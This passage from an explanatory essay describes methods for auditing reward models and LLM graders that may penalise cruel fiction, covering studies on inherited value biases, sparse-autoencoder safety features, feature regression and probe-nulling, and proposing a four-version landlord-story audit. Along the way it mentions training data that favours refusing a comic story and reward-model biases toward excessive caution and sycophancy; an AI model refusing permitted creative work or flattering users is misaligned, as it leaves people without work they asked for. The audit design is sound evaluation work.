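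Token search is limited because a story's morality rarely depends on one word. It can detect that a grader penalizes the word "vermin", but not that the grader penalizes a story in which a landlord evicts an old man in polite language. An auditor could get somewhat closer to detecting the second penalty by scoring every possible replacement for one word in the landlord's last insult, with the rest of the story fixed.

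Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for the source of such preferences. They used 54 versions of the question to compare ten reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. When the question was positive, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

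The researchers then trained a reward model from each family on the same 77,000 or so preference pairs. They focused on words for personal achievement, which Llama favoured, and words for relationships, which Gemma favoured. The difference between the two reward models shrank only during the first third of training. In further runs, largely removing the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and two outside reward models still differed after more than 630,000.

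A penalty for cruelty might therefore come partly from the underlying language model, and replacing the labellers might not remove it. An auditor can test this by training two reward models on the same preference pairs but from different starting models, then scoring the same stories with both. Neither project scored stories, so it is only a guess that a Gemma-based grader, which ranks "care" words higher, would give a lower score to a story about a cruel landlord.

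### Looking inside the reward model

An auditor with access to a reward model's internal activity can look for the penalty there. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs, then used a sparse autoencoder to split each model's activity into 16,384 features. OpenAI's researchers used the same tool to find the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o.

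To find the features related to safety, they compared each one's total activity in the chosen responses, h⁺, with its total in the rejected ones, h⁻:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative s for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32. They treated those with a positive s as safe and those with a negative s as unsafe. Each preference pair then gets a score of its own:

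pair score = Φ(chosen)/length of chosen − Φ(rejected)/length of rejected

Φ is the total activity of the safe features minus that of the unsafe ones. A positive Φ means the chosen response looks safer than the rejected one.

In one of the published examples, a user asked for a story that linked offensive character traits to a French accent. The rejected response introduced Monsieur LeMaxime "The Magnifique" Cassepain, a boastful and arrogant Frenchman. The chosen response declined to write the story because it could be hurtful.

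The pair's score is −1.30, so by this measure the refusal looks less safe than the story, and the example doesn't show that the reward model punishes comedy. It illustrates a feature that the researchers list as unsafe, though they describe it as responding to text about avoiding violence and showing respect. In another example for the same feature, a user wanted tips for a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The chosen response gave them, the rejected one refused, and the score was +2.66. The feature may well respond to excessive caution, which is usually rejected in the training data.

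"Chosen" is also only a dataset label. Shi and colleagues do not report the reward for either response about the Frenchman, so the example doesn't show which one the reward model preferred. But the training data did include a pair in which a refusal was chosen over a comic story, and enough pairs like that could teach a reward model to give such stories lower scores.

Changing a feature's activity gives better evidence than reading examples. Shi and colleagues took a feature that responds to refusals and to discouraging violence and multiplied its activity by five. This raised the scores of chosen responses by an average of 1.04 across 20 safety-related pairs and 0.02 across 20 ordinary ones. They also found a feature for insults and derogatory language. An auditor could switch that feature off while scoring the landlord story and see how much its score rises.

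This test could still miss part of the penalty, because some of it may come from features that GPT-4o did not rate as relevant to safety. Switching off the insult feature could also remove points the story deserved, because the reward model might use that feature to detect that the landlord is in character. Shi and colleagues tried the method only on small models, the largest with about four billion parameters.

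### Separating intended from unintended qualities

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimated what a reward model values from existing text, without rewriting it. They distinguish target features, which the developer meant to reward, from spoiler features, which the model learned to reward or penalise by accident. GPT-4 Turbo labelled responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data for 19 features, including harmlessness, eloquence and sexually explicit content. The researchers then fitted an equation to the rewards:

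reward = baseline for the prompt + sum of (β × feature present) + error

Each β estimates how many points a feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same. Revel and colleagues fitted the equation to a reward model before and after it trained on this data. The β for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the β for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Final rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2, so the 2.09 points for harmlessness were a substantial effect.

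For a brief that asks for cruelty, craft would be a target feature and cruelty a spoiler. The before-and-after comparison would be especially useful because it could show how much of any penalty for cruelty came from the preference pairs and how much was already there.

The weak point is the labelling, because if the model that labels the stories rates cruel ones as less eloquent, the equation will attribute part of the moral penalty to eloquence. Revel and colleagues have evidence that labelling models and reward models can share such judgements, even when trained separately. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice 86% of the time where the reward model had agreed with it both before and after training, but only 34% of the time where the reward model had disagreed both times. Some of the human labels may have been mistakes, but the result is a good reason not to rely on one language model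 to certify another as unbiased.

### Removing a penalty after finding it

Probe-nulling is a repair that requires no retraining. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, collect examples with and without an unwanted attribute and average the reward model's final internal activity for each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, is a direction p called a probe. They then remove that direction from the activity h for every new text:

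h′ = h − (p · h)p

The method reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. These biases can be large. For example, when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the five reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

A developer could build a probe from cruel stories and mild versions of the same stories by taking the difference between the two groups' average activity in the reward model. If the model's last step is linear, the reward is w · h plus a constant, where h is the activity entering that step and w is the step's weights. The average reward gap between the groups is then w · (average activity for mild − average activity for cruel). Removing the probe's direction from h removes that difference in activity, which reduces the average gap on those stories to zero. Cruel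 stories that averaged 0.8 and mild ones that averaged 2.0 would end up with the same average reward.

Developers don't always want equal scores. When the brief asks for cruelty, the cruel story should usually score higher, but the repaired model has lost some of the information it needs to prefer that story. If the mild versions were also worse written, the repair would remove the difference in quality too. The repair could make the reward model less able to penalize an assistant that insults its users.

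This kind of repair may also fail to remove disapproval on new stories. Fein and colleagues found that removing one direction did not work well for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, or for a preference for the style of particular language models. They think these biases are too closely tied to context. Disapproval of cruelty probably depends on context as well, since the same insult can suit one brief but not another.

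### An audit with four versions of a story

An auditor can separate craft from cruelty in fiction by varying both, though none of these methods was designed for that. Suppose the brief asks for a story narrated by a cruel landlord, and the auditor prepares four versions. Two are well written and two are weak, with flat dialogue, clichés and slack pacing. In each pair, one landlord is cruel and the other is only a bit rude. The two cruel versions contain the same events and insults.

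| | Cruel | Mild | Mild minus cruel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong craft | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Weak craft | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Strong minus weak | 0.7 | 0.7 | |

These invented scores include the two from the opening example, 0.8 for story A and 1.3 for story B. The other two versions show the separate effects of writing quality and cruelty. Better writing raises the score by 0.7 whether the landlord is cruel or mild, and cruelty lowers it by 1.2 whether the writing is strong or weak. Story A scores 0.5 lower than story B because it gains 0.7 for better writing and loses 1.2 for cruelty.

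The two gaps can differ. Suppose the weak cruel story scored 1.0 instead of 0.1. Cruelty would then lower the score by 1.2 in strong writing but only 0.3 in weak writing, perhaps because good prose makes the cruelty more vivid. The strong cruel story would score 0.2 lower than the weak one. With a β of 0.5, training would lead a language model to write the strong cruel story only about two-thirds as often as the weak one, if both started out equally likely.

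One set of four stories isn't enough, because other details of the text also affect the score. If the score gap between mild and cruel versions had a standard deviation of 2 points across sets, an auditor would need about 170 sets to estimate the average gap to within 0.3 points with 95% confidence. Several rewrites of the same story don't count as separate sets.

Graders also use very different scales. Across the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested in 2025, the variance of the scores for single words ranged from less than 0.001 to about 12. To compare graders, the auditor can divide the penalty by the craft effect. Here the ratio is 1.2/0.7, so cruelty lowers the score about 1.7 times as much as going from strong to weak writing does. If an LLM judge only picks winners, the auditor can show it each pair in both orders and convert the share of wins, p, into a gap of log(p/(1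 − p)).

### A second brief and expert readers

The first brief asked for cruelty, so the mild stories should score lower because they follow it less well. If a grader still scores them 1.2 higher, it may have a larger problem than the table shows. To check, the auditor scores the same four stories under a second brief that asks only for a story about a landlord and his tenant. Only the gaps between stories, not the raw scores, are comparable across the two briefs.

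Expert readers, such as editors, novelists or critics who know the genre, provide the standard by judging which story in each pair better does what the brief asked. They shouldn't know the grader's scores, who wrote each version or what the audit is testing. If every pair set a cruel landlord against a kind one, the readers would soon guess what was being tested, so the auditor should mix in pairs that differ in other ways.

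Suppose the readers pick the strong story over the weak one 67% of the time. That corresponds to a gap of 0.7, which matches the grader's craft effect, so the two scales are comparable. The comparison between mild and cruel stories might then look like this:

| Brief | Grader's gap (mild minus cruel) | Readers' gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention cruelty | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Asks for cruelty | 1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 |

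Readers split evenly when the brief doesn't mention cruelty, so the grader's entire gap of 1.2 is a disapproval penalty. When the brief specifies cruelty, readers pick the cruel story 69% of the time, a gap of −0.8. The grader's gap is still 1.2, so the grader gives the cruel story no credit for following the brief, which adds 0.8 to the error.

A grader that penalized cruelty just as much but gave full credit for following the brief would have a gap of 0.4 when the brief asked for cruelty. Preference pairs in which only one response follows the brief might fix the missing credit, but they wouldn't necessarily remove the penalty for cruelty.

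Expert readers can also disapprove of a story's content, and this may lower their ratings of its craft, as happened with quality ratings in some of the psychological experiments. The auditor can compare readers who enjoy dark fiction with readers who don't. If the two groups disagree about which story is better written, the auditor should report a separate penalty relative to each group's ratings.

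### Softening a villain also changes the craft

The main objection to this design is that making the landlord kind also changes the rest of the story. His boasts drive the plot and supply the jokes, so the story may lose its tension without them. A grader that scores the kind version lower, or not much higher, may be responding to that loss. On the view that moral faults can be artistic faults, the moral and artistic qualities of some stories can't be separated even in principle. The auditor can avoid most of that dispute by using ironic stories, since none of the philosophers' positions implies that these should score lower for cruelty.

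Editing a story to change its moral content can also change its quality, but the direction of the resulting error is partly predictable. If softening the cruel landlord weakens the story, a fair grader should score the mild version lower. A grader that scores it 1.2 points higher instead probably penalizes cruelty by more than 1.2 points. Adding cruelty to a mild story can make the penalty look larger than it is, because clumsily added insults can make the cruel version worse.

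It therefore helps to rewrite in both directions, softening cruel stories and adding cruelty to mild ones. Suppose the mild version outscores the cruel one by 0.9 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. If rewriting lowers the score equally in both directions, the penalty for cruelty is the average, 1.2, and rewriting lowers the score by 0.3. The same reasoning separated the effect of villainy from the effect of rewriting in the role-play profiles. Rewriting may do more damage in one direction, however, so the expert readers should also compare each rewrite with its original on craft alone.

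The auditor can also measure how much the score changes when writers alter a character in a morally neutral way. For example, they could turn a talkative landlord into a terse one, with about as many edits as it takes to turn a cruel landlord into a mild one. If that typically moves the score by 0.3 in either direction, a difference of 0.3 between the cruel and mild stories is little evidence of a penalty, but a consistent difference of 1.2 is much harder to explain as a side effect of editing.

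A smaller edit could avoid much of the problem. The landlord could deliver the same insults and boasts in both versions, while one sentence near the beginning changes the tenant from a poor old man to a retired torturer living under a false name. Almost every word would be identical, so a large difference in score would be hard to attribute to the prose. This edit would detect only a penalty for cruelty to someone who doesn't deserve it. A grader that penalizes all insults would give both versions the same low score, and the auditor would still need the full rewrite to detect that penalty.
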